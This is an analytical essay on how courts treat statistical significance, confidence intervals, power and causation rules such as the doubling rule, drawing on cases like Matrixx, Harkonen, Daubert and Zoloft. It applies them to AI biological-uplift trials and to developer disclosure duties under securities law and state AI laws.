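
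In a brief in the case, the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak took the argument too far, telling the Court that a p-value of 9% means odds of about ten to one that an effect is real. This is the common mistake of reading a p-value as the probability that chance explains a result. Kaye gives a counterexample with coins drawn from a bag, in which the p-value is 9% but the odds are about nine to one *against* the effect.

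### Harkonen and the subgroup

In *United States v. Harkonen*, the misleading statement involved a result with a very low p-value. W. Scott Harkonen ran InterMune, whose drug Actimmune was approved for two rare childhood diseases. He hoped to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, at about $50,000 per patient per year. InterMune tested it in a randomized trial of 330 patients. The primary endpoint was survival without worsening lung function, and survival alone ranked seventh among ten secondary endpoints.

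The p-values below come from the government's account of the case to the Supreme Court, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Raman and Rao, 2013). The death counts for all patients come from Schachtman Law's *The (Clinical) Trial by Franz Kafka* (2012).

| Outcome | When chosen | Deaths with the drug | Deaths in the comparison group | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without worsening lungs (primary) | Before the results | – | – | 0.52 |
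| Survival, all patients | Before the results | 16 of 162 | 28 of 168 | 0.084 |
| Survival, patients with better lung function | After the results | 3 of 90 | 12 of 92 | 0.024 |
| Survival, mild or moderate disease | After the results | 6 of 126 | 21 of 128 | 0.004 |

The last result came from a third round of analysis. After the first round gave a p-value of 0.024, Harkonen had his chief statistician divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, using definitions that InterMune chose, and then combine the first two groups. Subtracting the last row of the table from the second shows that 10 of 36 severe patients died on the drug, compared with 7 of 40 on the placebo. An effective drug might conceivably help only healthier patients, but picking the most flattering way to divide the data would also be expected to produce this pattern. The original plan already listed 19 endpoints,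 including eight exploratory ones. A Bonferroni correction for those 19 alone would have lowered the cut-off to about 0.0026, so a p-value of 0.004 would not have been significant.

In August 2002 InterMune issued a press release headed "Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". Its subheading claimed a 70% reduction in deaths among patients with mild to moderate disease. The release disclosed that the trial had missed its primary endpoint, but not that it had also missed all ten secondary endpoints or that the company had found the subgroup after seeing the data. Several experts had told Harkonen that the survival result might be due to chance. He kept his clinical staff from reading the full draft and told his statistician not to send the FDA every analysis.

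In 2009 a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to defraud) and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine.

### The appeals and the pardon

Harkonen thought that *Matrixx* should have cleared him. The government had supported the investors in that case and told the Supreme Court that experts can infer causation without statistical significance. Yet it had prosecuted him for drawing a causal conclusion from a trial that missed its endpoints. The trial judge called the two positions "entirely consistent" because the jury had convicted Harkonen for misrepresenting the results. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), writing that "Harkonen's scientific methods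 were not on trial". The court accepted that a genuine scientific debate is not fraud, but held that a statement can be fraudulent without being literally false and that the jury had enough evidence of intent to deceive.

Schachtman Law, which writes from a defense lawyer's standpoint, considers the government's positions duplicitous. In its view, Harkonen's claim that the trial "demonstrated" a benefit was an inference, and an inference is not false just because an expert disagrees with it. It adds that an earlier successful trial gave him some reason for optimism. However, that trial had only 18 patients, and Verrilli and colleagues say its methods were later questioned.

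The more serious weakness in the conviction is that the jury heard only one side of the statistical argument, because Harkonen's lawyers decided at the last moment not to call the experts they had ready to testify. In *United States of America v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D* (2017), the Ninth Circuit called his later evidence "compelling, especially in light of *Matrixx*" but refused to vacate the conviction because it found no change in the controlling law and no "manifest injustice". Both of the Ninth Circuit's decisions are unpublished and do not bind later courts. They are poor authority on how to interpret a subgroup, but more useful on what a company must disclose when it advertises one.

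The Supreme Court twice declined to hear the case. President Trump pardoned Harkonen on January 19, 2021 (McConnell, 2023). In a dispute over who should pay for Harkonen's defense, a Delaware judge held that the pardon had not erased the conviction (Cook, 2023, *InterMune, Inc., and Roche Holdings, Inc. v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D*). The following year the same judge let an affiliate of Roche, which had bought InterMune, recover $5.9 million in legal fees from Harkonen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roche Wins $6 Million From Pharma Fraudster Pardoned by Trump* (2024).

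### Denying a risk and claiming a benefit

Both cases depended on what the company had led people to believe and what it had left out, so a p-value did not settle either one. Matrixx could not defend a reassuring statement by arguing that the unfavorable evidence was not statistically significant, and a p-value of 0.004 did not excuse Harkonen's enthusiastic statement. The cases were at very different stages. The investors in *Matrixx* needed only plausible allegations, while Harkonen's prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

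Evidence that is too weak to support a statement can still make the opposite statement misleading. Suppose that more patients had died on Actimmune than on the placebo, again with a p-value of 0.084. The trial would not have proved the drug deadly. But if InterMune had announced that the drug's safety was "well established", as Matrixx did with Zicam, investors could have argued that the deaths made that statement misleading.

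Verrilli and colleagues made a similar distinction when they defended the conviction. They argued that Harkonen's experts had at most called the survival benefit a defensible inference from inconclusive data, while the press release presented it as proven. On that view, Harkonen might have avoided prosecution by writing that the trial had failed but that an analysis done afterwards suggested a benefit worth testing.

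### Announcing "no significant uplift"

An AI developer could run into the same problem if, after the invented trial with its 16 successes against 10, it issued a press release stating that "a randomized trial found no significant uplift from our model". The statement is statistically correct, but many readers would take it to mean that the model gives no help worth worrying about. The trial did not show that, because its confidence interval is wide enough to include a tripling of the success rate.

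Whether the press release is unlawfully misleading would depend on what else the company knew and published. If a wide interval is the only problem, the developer has a fairly good defense, because it reported a real result and did not claim that the model was safe. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Imperfect Methodology Used By Pharmaceutical Company Does Not* (2012) describes *In re Rigel*, in which investors alleged that a drug company had used an imperfect method to present its trial results. The court held that this was not enough for a securities claim. Publishing the counts would strengthen the developer's defense, since anyone could then calculate the interval. The defense would be weaker if the release also said that the trial "confirms" the model is safe.

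Secondary results are harder to judge. A company might leave out that people with the model finished several steps sooner and made fewer mistakes. In its defense, it could quote the government's witness in *Harkonen*, a statistician who testified that analyses chosen after the results are "notoriously unreliable". But that testimony was about using such analyses to claim a benefit. Here they point to a danger that the company has played down, and under *Matrixx* even inconclusive signs of danger can be material. The company's position would be worst if it had analyzed the data in several ways and published only the null results, because it would then be selecting results much as Harkonen did.

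OpenAI's summary of its GPT-4 trial was stronger than its evidence, but a footnote in the report disclosed the less reassuring result on total accuracy. An investor would therefore struggle to argue that OpenAI had hidden it.

Worrying reports from experts would bring the developer closest to *Matrixx*. Suppose two virologists hired to test the model had warned the company that the model corrected mistakes that usually only a specialist would catch. Like the doctors' reports about Zicam, their warnings have no comparison group and cannot produce a meaningful p-value. But the virologists are experts, their warnings are specific, and they have explained how the model might help an attacker. A court could well find "something more", especially if the company had publicly dismissed such concerns as unfounded. If the company had also stopped the virologists from publishing, or quietly ordered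 a second study, investors could use that to argue that it took the warnings seriously.

### Investors and attorneys general

Under Rule 10b-5, investors can recover compensation for a misleading statement about uplift only if they bought or sold securities, relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Section 10(b) covers securities that are not listed on an exchange, so a privately held developer is not exempt. Proving materiality may be difficult, because investors care about uplift mainly as a threat to the business. A trial result about a minor research model might not matter to them. It would matter much more if the model brought in most of the company's revenue and the result could lead a government to restrict it.

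The same reasoning applies to a prospectus, the document a company gives investors when it offers shares to the public. Developers will probably warn there that criminals might misuse their models, but a general warning may not be enough if the company already has specific evidence. The investors in *Matrixx* complained that the company had warned that lawsuits might hurt it without disclosing that two customers had already sued. A developer that wrote "our models could provide uplift" when it already had trial results suggesting that they did would face a similar complaint.

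Criminal charges are possible but less likely. A prosecutor would have to prove intent to defraud beyond a reasonable doubt, which would be hard if the developer had followed its original plan for the trial. An executive who rewrote the plan until the results no longer showed uplift, then used those results to sell the model, would be at greater risk of conviction.

An attorney general suing over a misleading statement under SB 53 would have an easier task than investors, because she would not have to show that anyone traded shares or lost money. A court might borrow the total-mix test to decide what is material, but it would have to replace the reasonable investor, perhaps with a reasonable member of the public or a safety official. Either might care about a possible tripling of novices' success even if it didn't threaten revenue. The company's state of mind would still matter because the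 law exempts statements made in good faith, but the developer would probably have to prove good faith, whereas investors must prove that a company intended to deceive them or was reckless.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges misleading statements, though not about uplift. To win such a case, the state could compare what the company told the public with what the company's own staff and experts had told it, and may not have to show that a particular p-value was wrong.

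Under securities law, Matrixx could have avoided liability by saying less, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments. If a developer relied on the invented trial, the safest summary would give the counts and add that the trial was too small to rule out a threefold increase.

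## Statistical significance as proof of causation in court

The investors in *Matrixx* did not have to prove that Zicam harmed anyone. A person injured in an attack who sues the developer of the attacker's AI model has a harder task, because she must prove that the model helped cause her injury. Courts in injury cases usually distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in the plaintiff's case. With an AI model, the general question is largely whether it gives uplift, and the specific question is whether this attacker would have failed without it.

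Statistical significance can come up at two stages. First the judge decides whether the fact finder may hear an expert's opinion (admissibility). If the expert testifies, the court may still decide that the evidence is too weak to support a verdict (sufficiency). Plaintiffs without significant results have lost at both stages.

### The judge as gatekeeper

Much of the law on this subject comes from lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug that Merrell Dow sold for morning sickness. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), two boys blamed their limb defects on the drug, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The boys' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, comparisons of chemical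 structure, and an unpublished reanalysis of the published data.

The lower courts rejected the boys' evidence because scientists did not generally accept that kind of reanalysis. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not a precondition for admitting scientific evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the trial judge must instead check that an expert's testimony "rests on a reliable foundation" and is relevant to the case. The Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it.

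A randomized uplift trial does well on most of these criteria. Other researchers can repeat it, the significance level limits the rate of false positives, and a power calculation gives the rate of false negatives. Kaye and Stern expect courts to admit most suitably designed statistical studies, and say the parties more often dispute how much a study proves. But an expert witness usually wants to conclude more than the study shows, and an opponent can challenge that inference separately.

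The plaintiff in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Robert Joiner, was an electrician with lung cancer who had worked with transformer oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Because he was also a smoker with a family history of cancer, he claimed only that the PCBs had "promoted" the disease, according to LSU Law's *Evidentiary rulings under Daubert standard are to be reviewed*. His experts cited experiments on infant mice given massive doses, along with four studies of people. One of these, at a plant in Illinois, found somewhat more lung cancer deaths than expected, but the increase was not statistically significant and the researchers did not attribute it to PCBs.

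The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude the experts. Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner* summarizes the Court's reasoning that the studies were too unlike Joiner's situation and that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An expert's say-so can't close that gap. In an uplift case, an expert would face the same problem if she predicted 60% more attacks from a 60% gain on a laboratory task.

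Rule 702 later incorporated Joiner's requirement that judges examine an expert's factual basis and reasoning, as Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) notes. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 explicitly requires the party offering the expert to show that "it is more likely than not" that the testimony will help the fact finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. This preponderance standard already governed admissibility, but the committee behind the amendment complained that many judges had wrongly let juries decide whether the data were sufficient and the method was reliably applied.

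This use of the preponderance standard is easy to confuse with the burden of persuasion at trial. The judge asks whether the expert's work is probably reliable, not whether the model probably gives uplift. She could admit careful testimony about the invented uplift trial and still doubt that 16 successes against 10 prove uplift.

These are federal rules, but an attorney general would probably enforce SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in state court. California's judges are also gatekeepers, and the state's Supreme Court adopted the idea of the analytical gap in *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). Courts in New York and Illinois still ask mainly whether scientists generally accept the expert's method. Random assignment would pass that test easily. The pooled Bayesian analysis in the Active Site trial might be disputed more, but Kaye and Stern observe that such methods have become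 popular for estimating several effects at once, which is how Hong and colleagues used theirs.

### Brock, Zoloft and Milward

Federal appeals courts differ on how much statistical significance matters once a plaintiff has to prove causation. One of the strictest decisions was another Bendectin case, *Brock v. Merrell Dow* (1989). A jury had found for the family of a girl with a limb defect. The Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict, holding that the family's case failed because they had offered no statistically significant epidemiological evidence (evidence from studies of disease in groups of people).

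The court's main concern was consistency, because juries had heard much the same evidence about Bendectin and reached opposite verdicts. It feared that this uncertainty would discourage companies from developing drugs. It allowed that later plaintiffs might succeed if new, statistically significant studies appeared. This made significance nearly a requirement, at least for a drug that researchers had already studied heavily.

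Kaye and Stern point out that *Brock* also contains a statistical mistake. Mothers of children with birth defects may be more likely to remember taking a drug, which biases studies that rely on memory. The court wrongly thought that a confidence interval accounted for this bias. If researchers interviewed every mother, sampling error would vanish but the bias would remain.

A rule like the one in *Brock* would make uplift cases very hard for plaintiffs to win. A 200-person trial would detect a real rise from 10% to 16% only about a quarter of the time. If the court also required a second trial of the same size to confirm the first, both would be significant only about 6% of the time. Another weakness of such a rule is that significance can depend on which test the researchers use, as it did for the cell-culture result in the Active Site trial. It is hard to see why a plaintiff should win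 or lose on that choice.

The Third Circuit took a more flexible approach in *In re Zoloft* (2017). Hundreds of families claimed that Zoloft, an antidepressant, had caused heart defects in their children. The trial judge excluded their statistician, Nicholas Jewell, and ended the cases for lack of evidence. On appeal, the families argued that the judge had in effect demanded repeated studies with statistically significant results.

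The Third Circuit disagreed about what she had done and declined to adopt a fixed rule about significance. It accepted that a drug can cause harm even if studies find nothing significant, for instance because they have too little power, and that a significant result can have a cause other than the drug. But it upheld the exclusion of Jewell's testimony because he had applied his methods inconsistently and had not adequately justified the differences.

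An expert on uplift could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she treats the cell-culture result as evidence that the models help, but dismisses the primary endpoint, four successes against five, as too small to mean anything. She can defend this if she applied the same criterion to both results, but not if she picked the one that favored her client. The cell-culture result does contain more information, because its confidence interval is much narrower.

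*Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011) gives experts the most latitude. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, developed a rare type of leukemia after working with products containing benzene. His toxicologist, Martyn Smith, had no strong statistical study of that type and relied on several kinds of evidence together, including benzene's known link to the broader family of leukemias and the way it damages chromosomes. The First Circuit held that the trial judge should have let Smith testify. The disease was so rare that a study large enough to reach significance was hardly feasible, and the judge had erred by assessing each piece of evidence separately when Smith's argument depended on all of them. The Supreme Court's remarks on causation in *Matrixx* support a similar view.

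Serious attacks are also too rare to study statistically, so an uplift expert might reason as Smith did. She could combine the large gains on biology problems that Zhang and colleagues found, the cell-culture result, and the model group's better performance on 21 of 22 smaller laboratory steps. The main risk is counting related evidence more than once, since the results for those 22 steps came from the same 153 people. Two of the strongest results also concern knowledge and single steps, not a completed attack.

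Milward won his first appeal but lost the case in 2016, when the First Circuit upheld the exclusion of his expert on specific causation. Some language in the first decision also treats weak factual support as a matter for the jury, which is hard to reconcile with the current Rule 702.

Of the three approaches, the one in *Zoloft* suits uplift evidence best. The published trials use different tasks, tests and corrections, so a party can nearly always find a result on whichever side of the 5% significance threshold helps its case. A judge who requires an expert to explain all the results by the same criteria will learn more than one who asks only for a p-value, and will give the expert less freedom than *Milward* seems to allow.

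### Two or three standard deviations

Discrimination law has a rule of thumb that comes from a footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). The Supreme Court wrote that for large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" between the expected and observed numbers would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. Rodrigo Partida had argued that Hidalgo County, Texas, kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. They made up 79.1% of the population, so about 688 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years should have been Mexican American, but only 339 were. The standard deviation (the typical chance variation) for a random draw of that size was about 12 people, so the shortfall of 349 was 29 standard deviations.

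Kaye and Stern translate the footnote's two thresholds into p-values of about 5% and 0.3%, which are far apart. In the invented trial, the gap between 16 and 10 successes is only 1.26 standard errors. Even 20 successes against 10, which is significant at the 5% level by the bell-curve method, falls just short of two standard errors. The model group would need 21 successes to exceed two standard errors and 27 to exceed three.

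In discrimination cases, the rule only excludes chance as a reasonable explanation and pushes the other side to offer a better one. In *Coleman v. Quaker Oats*, a disparity between older and younger workers had a p-value of 3 in 100 billion, but it disappeared once the analysis included other relevant factors, and it did not prove discrimination. In a randomized uplift trial, researchers assign volunteers by lot, which employers don't do when they choose workers. So if chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between groups, the model is usually the best remaining one.

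A large number of standard deviations also doesn't show that a difference is large. Kaye and Stern cite *Apsley v. Boeing*, where the p-value was 1 in 50,000 but the number of older workers hired differed from the expected figure by only about 50, out of nearly 7,300. The plaintiffs lost without a trial. By the same logic, a court could reasonably be unimpressed by an uplift trial with 1,100 successes in the group using the model and 1,000 in the group without it, out of 10,000 each. The gap is about 2.3 standard errors, but the model raises the success rate by only one percentage point.

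### The handbook on judges' desks

Judges can turn to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* for guidance on these questions. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies jointly released it on December 31, 2025. The manual isn't binding, but the law firm Dechert expects courts to consult it when ruling on expert testimony that could decide a case.

In their chapter on statistics, Kaye and Stern call the 5% and 1% significance levels "icons of science and the legal process" and recommend using them as guidelines. An expert may use a one-sided or a two-sided test, for example, as long as she explains her choice and how it affects the p-value. In *In re Urethane Antitrust Litigation* (2016), a federal judge quoted statisticians' warnings against rigid cut-offs to justify admitting findings with p-values of 7.2% and 19.2%, and suggested that even a result with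 a p-value of 50% might be admissible. Kaye and Stern object that a large p-value means the result is not reliable evidence for the party's claim, and that a very large one is a reason to exclude it.

The invented trial, at 21%, is close to the second of those findings. The best answer probably depends on what the expert plans to say. The data don't support testimony that the model raises success by 60%. She would describe the result accurately if she said that the trial estimated a 60% increase, that chance could easily explain it, and that the trial can't rule out a tripling. A judge could admit that second version on whether a risk was foreseeable but exclude it as proof that the model caused an attack.

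Kaye and Stern give similar advice on power. They would call a nonsignificant result from a low-power study "inconclusive rather than negative". Nonsignificant results can be persuasive evidence against a meaningful effect if the studies had a good chance of detecting one, which is why defendants rely on null studies. Low power explains why a trial might have missed a real effect, but a plaintiff still needs other evidence that the effect exists.

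Kaye and Stern also discuss *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), which bears on the disputes over OpenAI's and Active Site's trials. An expert had tested the effect of layoffs on older workers in several overlapping age groups. The Third Circuit held that *Daubert* did not require him to use a particular conservative correction for multiple tests. A judge who followed *Karlo* could therefore admit the cell-culture result without a Bonferroni correction, and the developer could raise the missing correction in cross-examination.

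The manual's fourth edition corrects some errors in the 2011 edition. In the 2011 edition, Green, Freedman and Gordis's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* described confidence intervals in a way that could lead readers to the same misinterpretation a federal court had made in *Turpin*, and at least one other court copied the passage. Kaye and Stern correct the error, and Schachtman Law welcomes the correction in *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals*. Schachtman Law had also complained, in *Power in the Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence*, that three chapters of the 2011 edition were not always consistent about statistical power. Older opinions that quote the manual may have the same problems.

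### The doubling rule

Even a highly significant result establishes only that an effect exists in a group. Many courts have used a risk ratio of 2 as the threshold for inferring from group data what caused one person's injury. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people succeed at a task without a model, and 20 of every 100 succeed with it. Ten of those 20 would have succeeded anyway, so a person picked at random from the 20 has a 50% chance of having succeeded because of the model. Above a ratio of 2, the chance exceeds 50%, which appears to meet the "more likely than not" standard.

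For any risk ratio (RR) above 1, the share of extra successes is (RR − 1)/RR. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction among the exposed. The table applies the formula to the invented trial and some of the published ones.

| Result | Risk ratio | (RR − 1)/RR |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial, cell culture | 1.25 | 20% |
| Active Site trial, typical task (pooled) | 1.42 | 30% |
| Invented trial | 1.6 | 37.5% |
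| Exact doubling | 2 | 50% |
| Los Alamos pilot | 3 | 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology problems | About 3.5 | About 71% |

The first edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published in 1994, helped spread the rule. Schachtman Law quotes its epidemiology chapter, which put the threshold for "more likely than not" at a relative risk above 2.0, and notes that the second edition was more nuanced. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the plaintiffs lost again, partly because their evidence did not show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. The court added that a plaintiff whose evidence showed a lower relative risk could combine it with other evidence about her own case.

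Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists many decisions that apply the rule. In one of them, a breast implant case, the court thought a ratio of 1.24 was too close to 1 to deserve serious consideration. It would presumably have thought the same of the cell-culture ratio of 1.25, whatever its p-value.

A ratio above 2 can also arise by chance. The Los Alamos ratio of 3 comes from three successes against one. If ChatGPT made no difference and everyone had a 40% chance of success, about 16% of trials that small would still show a ratio above 2 in its favor. The Texas Supreme Court guarded against this in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, by looking for statistical significance as well as a doubling of risk.

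In 1999 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland raised a more basic objection, that the fraction is not the probability of causation because it counts only extra cases and misses those that the exposure brought forward. If a chemical made everyone who would have developed cancer at 70 develop it at 60, the same number of people would eventually get cancer. The lifetime risk ratio would be 1 and the formula would give zero, even though the chemical brought every case forward by ten years.

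Something similar may have happened in the Active Site trial, where people with the models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Some of them would have succeeded later without a model. The formula excludes those people from the successes attributed to the model, although an attacker who finishes sooner may be harder to stop.

The fraction can also be too low because a model may help some people and mislead others. In the invented trial, the model might have helped nine people who would have failed and confused three who would have succeeded. The count would still be 16 against 10, but nine of the 16 successes, or 56%, would depend on the model. The totals alone can't show how many people it helped or misled, so even if we take the two success rates as exact, the probability that the model caused a given one of the 16 successes could be anything from 37.5% to 100%.

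So a developer can't argue that a ratio below 2 proves the model probably wasn't responsible. But the plaintiff has the burden of persuasion, and a range from 37.5% to 100% doesn't establish that the true figure is above 50%. She would need evidence about how the model helped.

In an AI misuse case, the plaintiff might have direct evidence about specific causation. If the attacker's conversations with the model survive, they could show that he had been stuck on one step for weeks until the model found his mistake, or that he asked only for facts he already had. Either would be better evidence about specific causation than an average result across trial volunteers. Plaintiffs in toxic injury cases rarely have comparable evidence, because doctors usually can't tell from a tumor what caused it.

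### One attacker or many possible misusers

The doubling rule was designed for a person who has already suffered an injury. Most claims about uplift concern a population of people who might misuse a model in the future, so a ratio of 2 has no special importance for those claims.

A regulator who applied the doubling rule could restrict a model that adds fewer successful attacks than one it leaves unrestricted. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people attempt an attack with one model, and their success rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. The risk ratio of 1.5 fails the doubling rule, but the model leads to about five additional successful attacks. Ten people use a second model, and their success rate rises from 1% to 3%. The risk ratio of 3 passes, but the expected number of additional successful attacks is 0.2.

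The risk ratio also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model. If a model doubled the number of attempts and left each person's chance of success unchanged, the number of successful attacks would double. But an uplift trial would still give a risk ratio of 1, because researchers decide how many people take part.

The state laws on catastrophic risk don't use the doubling rule either. Their definition covers models that may "materially contribute" to a disaster, and a contribution can be material even if the attacker would have had a fair chance of success without it. A ratio of 2 would matter if a company had named it in its safety framework, but Greenland's objection would not apply then, because the question would not be about a particular attacker.

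### Volunteers, substitute tasks and older models

An expert's evidence must also fit the question in the case. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Daubert* that a study can be valid for one purpose and not for another. In the Court's example, research on the moon's phases can help show whether a certain night was dark, but it can't show that someone was likely to behave irrationally that night unless there is good evidence for such a link.

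An uplift trial is good evidence about its own volunteers and tasks, which Kaye and Stern would call internal validity. Whether its results extend to attacks is a question of external validity, and they stress that confidence in this step has to come from knowledge outside the experiment. Under Rule 702, the party offering the expert has to supply that knowledge, so a lack of it can hurt either a state that offers a finding of uplift or a developer that offers a null result.

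| Gap | Finding of uplift, offered by the state | Null result, offered by the developer | Side the gap favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers are not attackers | Weaker if attackers are more skilled and need less help | Weaker if attackers are more determined and use the model better | Whoever opposes the trial |
| The trial turned off the models' safety filters | Weaker if the released product has effective filters | Stronger, since filters could only reduce the help | The developer |
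| Tasks stand in for the real ones | Weaker as proof of more attacks | Weaker if the model also helps with the missing steps | Usually the developer |
| Newer models have replaced those in the trial | Little change if newer models are at least as capable | Weaker, because newer models may succeed where older ones failed | The state |

The first gap, between the volunteers and real attackers, could bias the result in either direction. The volunteers in the Active Site trial were mostly undergraduates with little at stake. A real attacker might work harder, but might also have training that makes the model less useful. OpenAI's trial doesn't show which effect is larger, because its experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. Until someone compares experts and students using the same model, neither side can do much more than assert its view, which *Joiner* allows a judge to reject.

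How much the substitute tasks matter depends on whether the claim is about a ratio or a number. Suppose an attack requires five more steps after the laboratory task, each with a 50% chance of success with or without the model's help. Only one in 32 of the people who finished the task would complete the attack. The rise from 10% to 16% would become a rise from about 0.3% to 0.5%, which is less than a fifth of a percentage point, but the risk ratio would still be 1.6. An expert could therefore defend a claim about relative uplift more easily than a forecast of how many people would succeed.

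This usually favors the developer, since the state or the victim will normally be trying to prove that a laboratory result means real danger. The state could reply that assuming no help on the remaining steps is generous to the developer, and cite the operational gains in Amazon's chemical domain. But those gains were in written plans, so they don't show that the model would help someone carry out the steps.

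The age of the models is the one gap that clearly favors the state. If novices gained from models available in mid-2025, they would probably gain at least as much from more capable later models, unless the companies had improved their safeguards. A null result is harder to extend to newer models, because they might correct the mistakes that held people back, such as the wrong genetic sequences that older models suggested. The gap disappears if the lawsuit concerns a 2025 attack that used one of the trial's models.

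Either side could supplement an old trial without another eight weeks of laboratory work by giving the old and new models the same biology problems and comparing how much novices improve with each. If the new model helped much more, the state's expert would have data to support the claim that uplift had probably grown. A developer relying on the old null result would want to show that the new model gave no more help, or that its filters now blocked that help. Even then, the developer would have evidence only about answering questions.

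## Whether an underpowered null result can establish absence of uplift

A state's failure to prove that a model gives uplift does not prove that the model gives none. Small trials often leave a court without proof either way, because they usually produce a null result whether or not the model helps. A developer who wants to show that uplift is absent needs a different kind of evidence and a larger trial than most of those published so far.

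### One trial under two burdens

Suppose a court has to decide whether AI models raise novices' success on a typical laboratory task by at least half. On the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, the probability that they do is about 41%, so a state that had to prove the increase by a preponderance of the evidence would lose.

If a law barred the release of a model unless the developer proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the increase is smaller than that, the developer would also lose on the same evidence. The probability of a smaller increase is 59%, just below the 60% to 75% that most of the E.D.N.Y. judges wanted for this standard.

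Under a preponderance standard, moving the burden alone would not have changed the result. The developer wins either way because 59% is more than half. Once a fact finder has settled on a probability, the burden matters under that standard only if the probability is exactly 50%. It matters much more when the standard is higher, or when the evidence is too thin for the fact finder to settle on a probability.

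When it helps their case, lawyers on both sides distinguish between failing to show an effect and showing that there is none. Schachtman Law criticizes Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard medical professor, for implying that the failed trial of Actimmune showed that the drug did not work, when the trial had only failed to show that it did. The criticism is correct, and it applies equally to a developer who cites a failure to find uplift as proof of safety.

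### How the Active Site trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues planned their trial to detect a large effect. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence of three tasks. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 75 people per group give 90% power to detect that difference, and the trial's groups had 76 and 77 people.

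The plan implied about 14 successes in one group and 31 in the other, but the actual numbers were five and four. When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends mostly on the number of successes, so recruiting 153 people added little precision. The standard error of the log risk ratio was 0.65, compared with about 0.28 under the plan.

Hong and colleagues used the success rate in the internet group to calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power for an odds ratio of 3. The trial was planned to have 90% power to detect an odds ratio of about 2.9, so its power to detect an effect of roughly that size had fallen to 73%. These figures may be too high, because they are close to what the bell-curve test in the original plan would give, and the researchers actually used Fisher's exact test. Under that test, the power is only about 23% for an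 odds ratio of 2 and 58% for an odds ratio of 3.

If the outside experts' forecast of 12% and 27% had been right, the trial would have had more power, but still only about 76%.

The trial was underpowered to detect a doubling, but it had more than enough power to detect the absolute gain the researchers had planned for, which was 21.6 percentage points. Starting from 6.6%, a gain of that size would take the model group to about 28%, and the original test would detect it about 97% of the time.

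The table shows how many people a trial needs under different assumptions. The last three rows are for a success rate double that of the internet group.

| Success rates to tell apart | Test | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (the plan) | One-sided, 5% | 90% | 75 |
| 12% and 27% (the experts' forecast) | One-sided, 5% | 90% | 118 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | Two-sided, 5% | 80% | 320 |
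| 6.6% and 13.2% | Two-sided, 5% | 95% | 530 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | Two-sided, 0.5% | 80% | 540 |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for uplift studies, recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, on the grounds that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The 0.5% significance level comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. The two proposals need trials of about the same size, but the first uses the extra participants to reduce the chance of missing a real effect, while the second uses them to reduce the chance of a false alarm. The first is the better choice for a trial meant to support a claim of safety.

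Trials of that size would be expensive. According to a post for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a four-person team full-time for more than a year. The post's author, who helped run the trial, thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

The choice of task also matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. But the Active Site trial shows that when a task is so hard that the model group rarely finishes it either, researchers have almost nothing to compare. A hard task works well for detecting a model that turns novices into competent technicians, but poorly for detecting one that doubles a small chance of success.

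### Power calculated from the result

Some researchers calculate power after a trial by assuming that the true effect equals the one they observed. This "observed power" is useless for interpreting a null result because it only restates the p-value. A result exactly at the 5% cut-off has an observed power of about 50%, so every null result has less than that. If an expert argues that a trial was null only because its observed power was low, the same argument would apply to every other null result.

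In the invented trial, with 16 successes against 10, the observed power is 24% and the p-value is 0.21. Either figure determines the other. In the Active Site trial, the model group did slightly worse than the internet group, so the observed power to find an improvement was about 2%. That figure does not show whether the trial could have detected a doubling.

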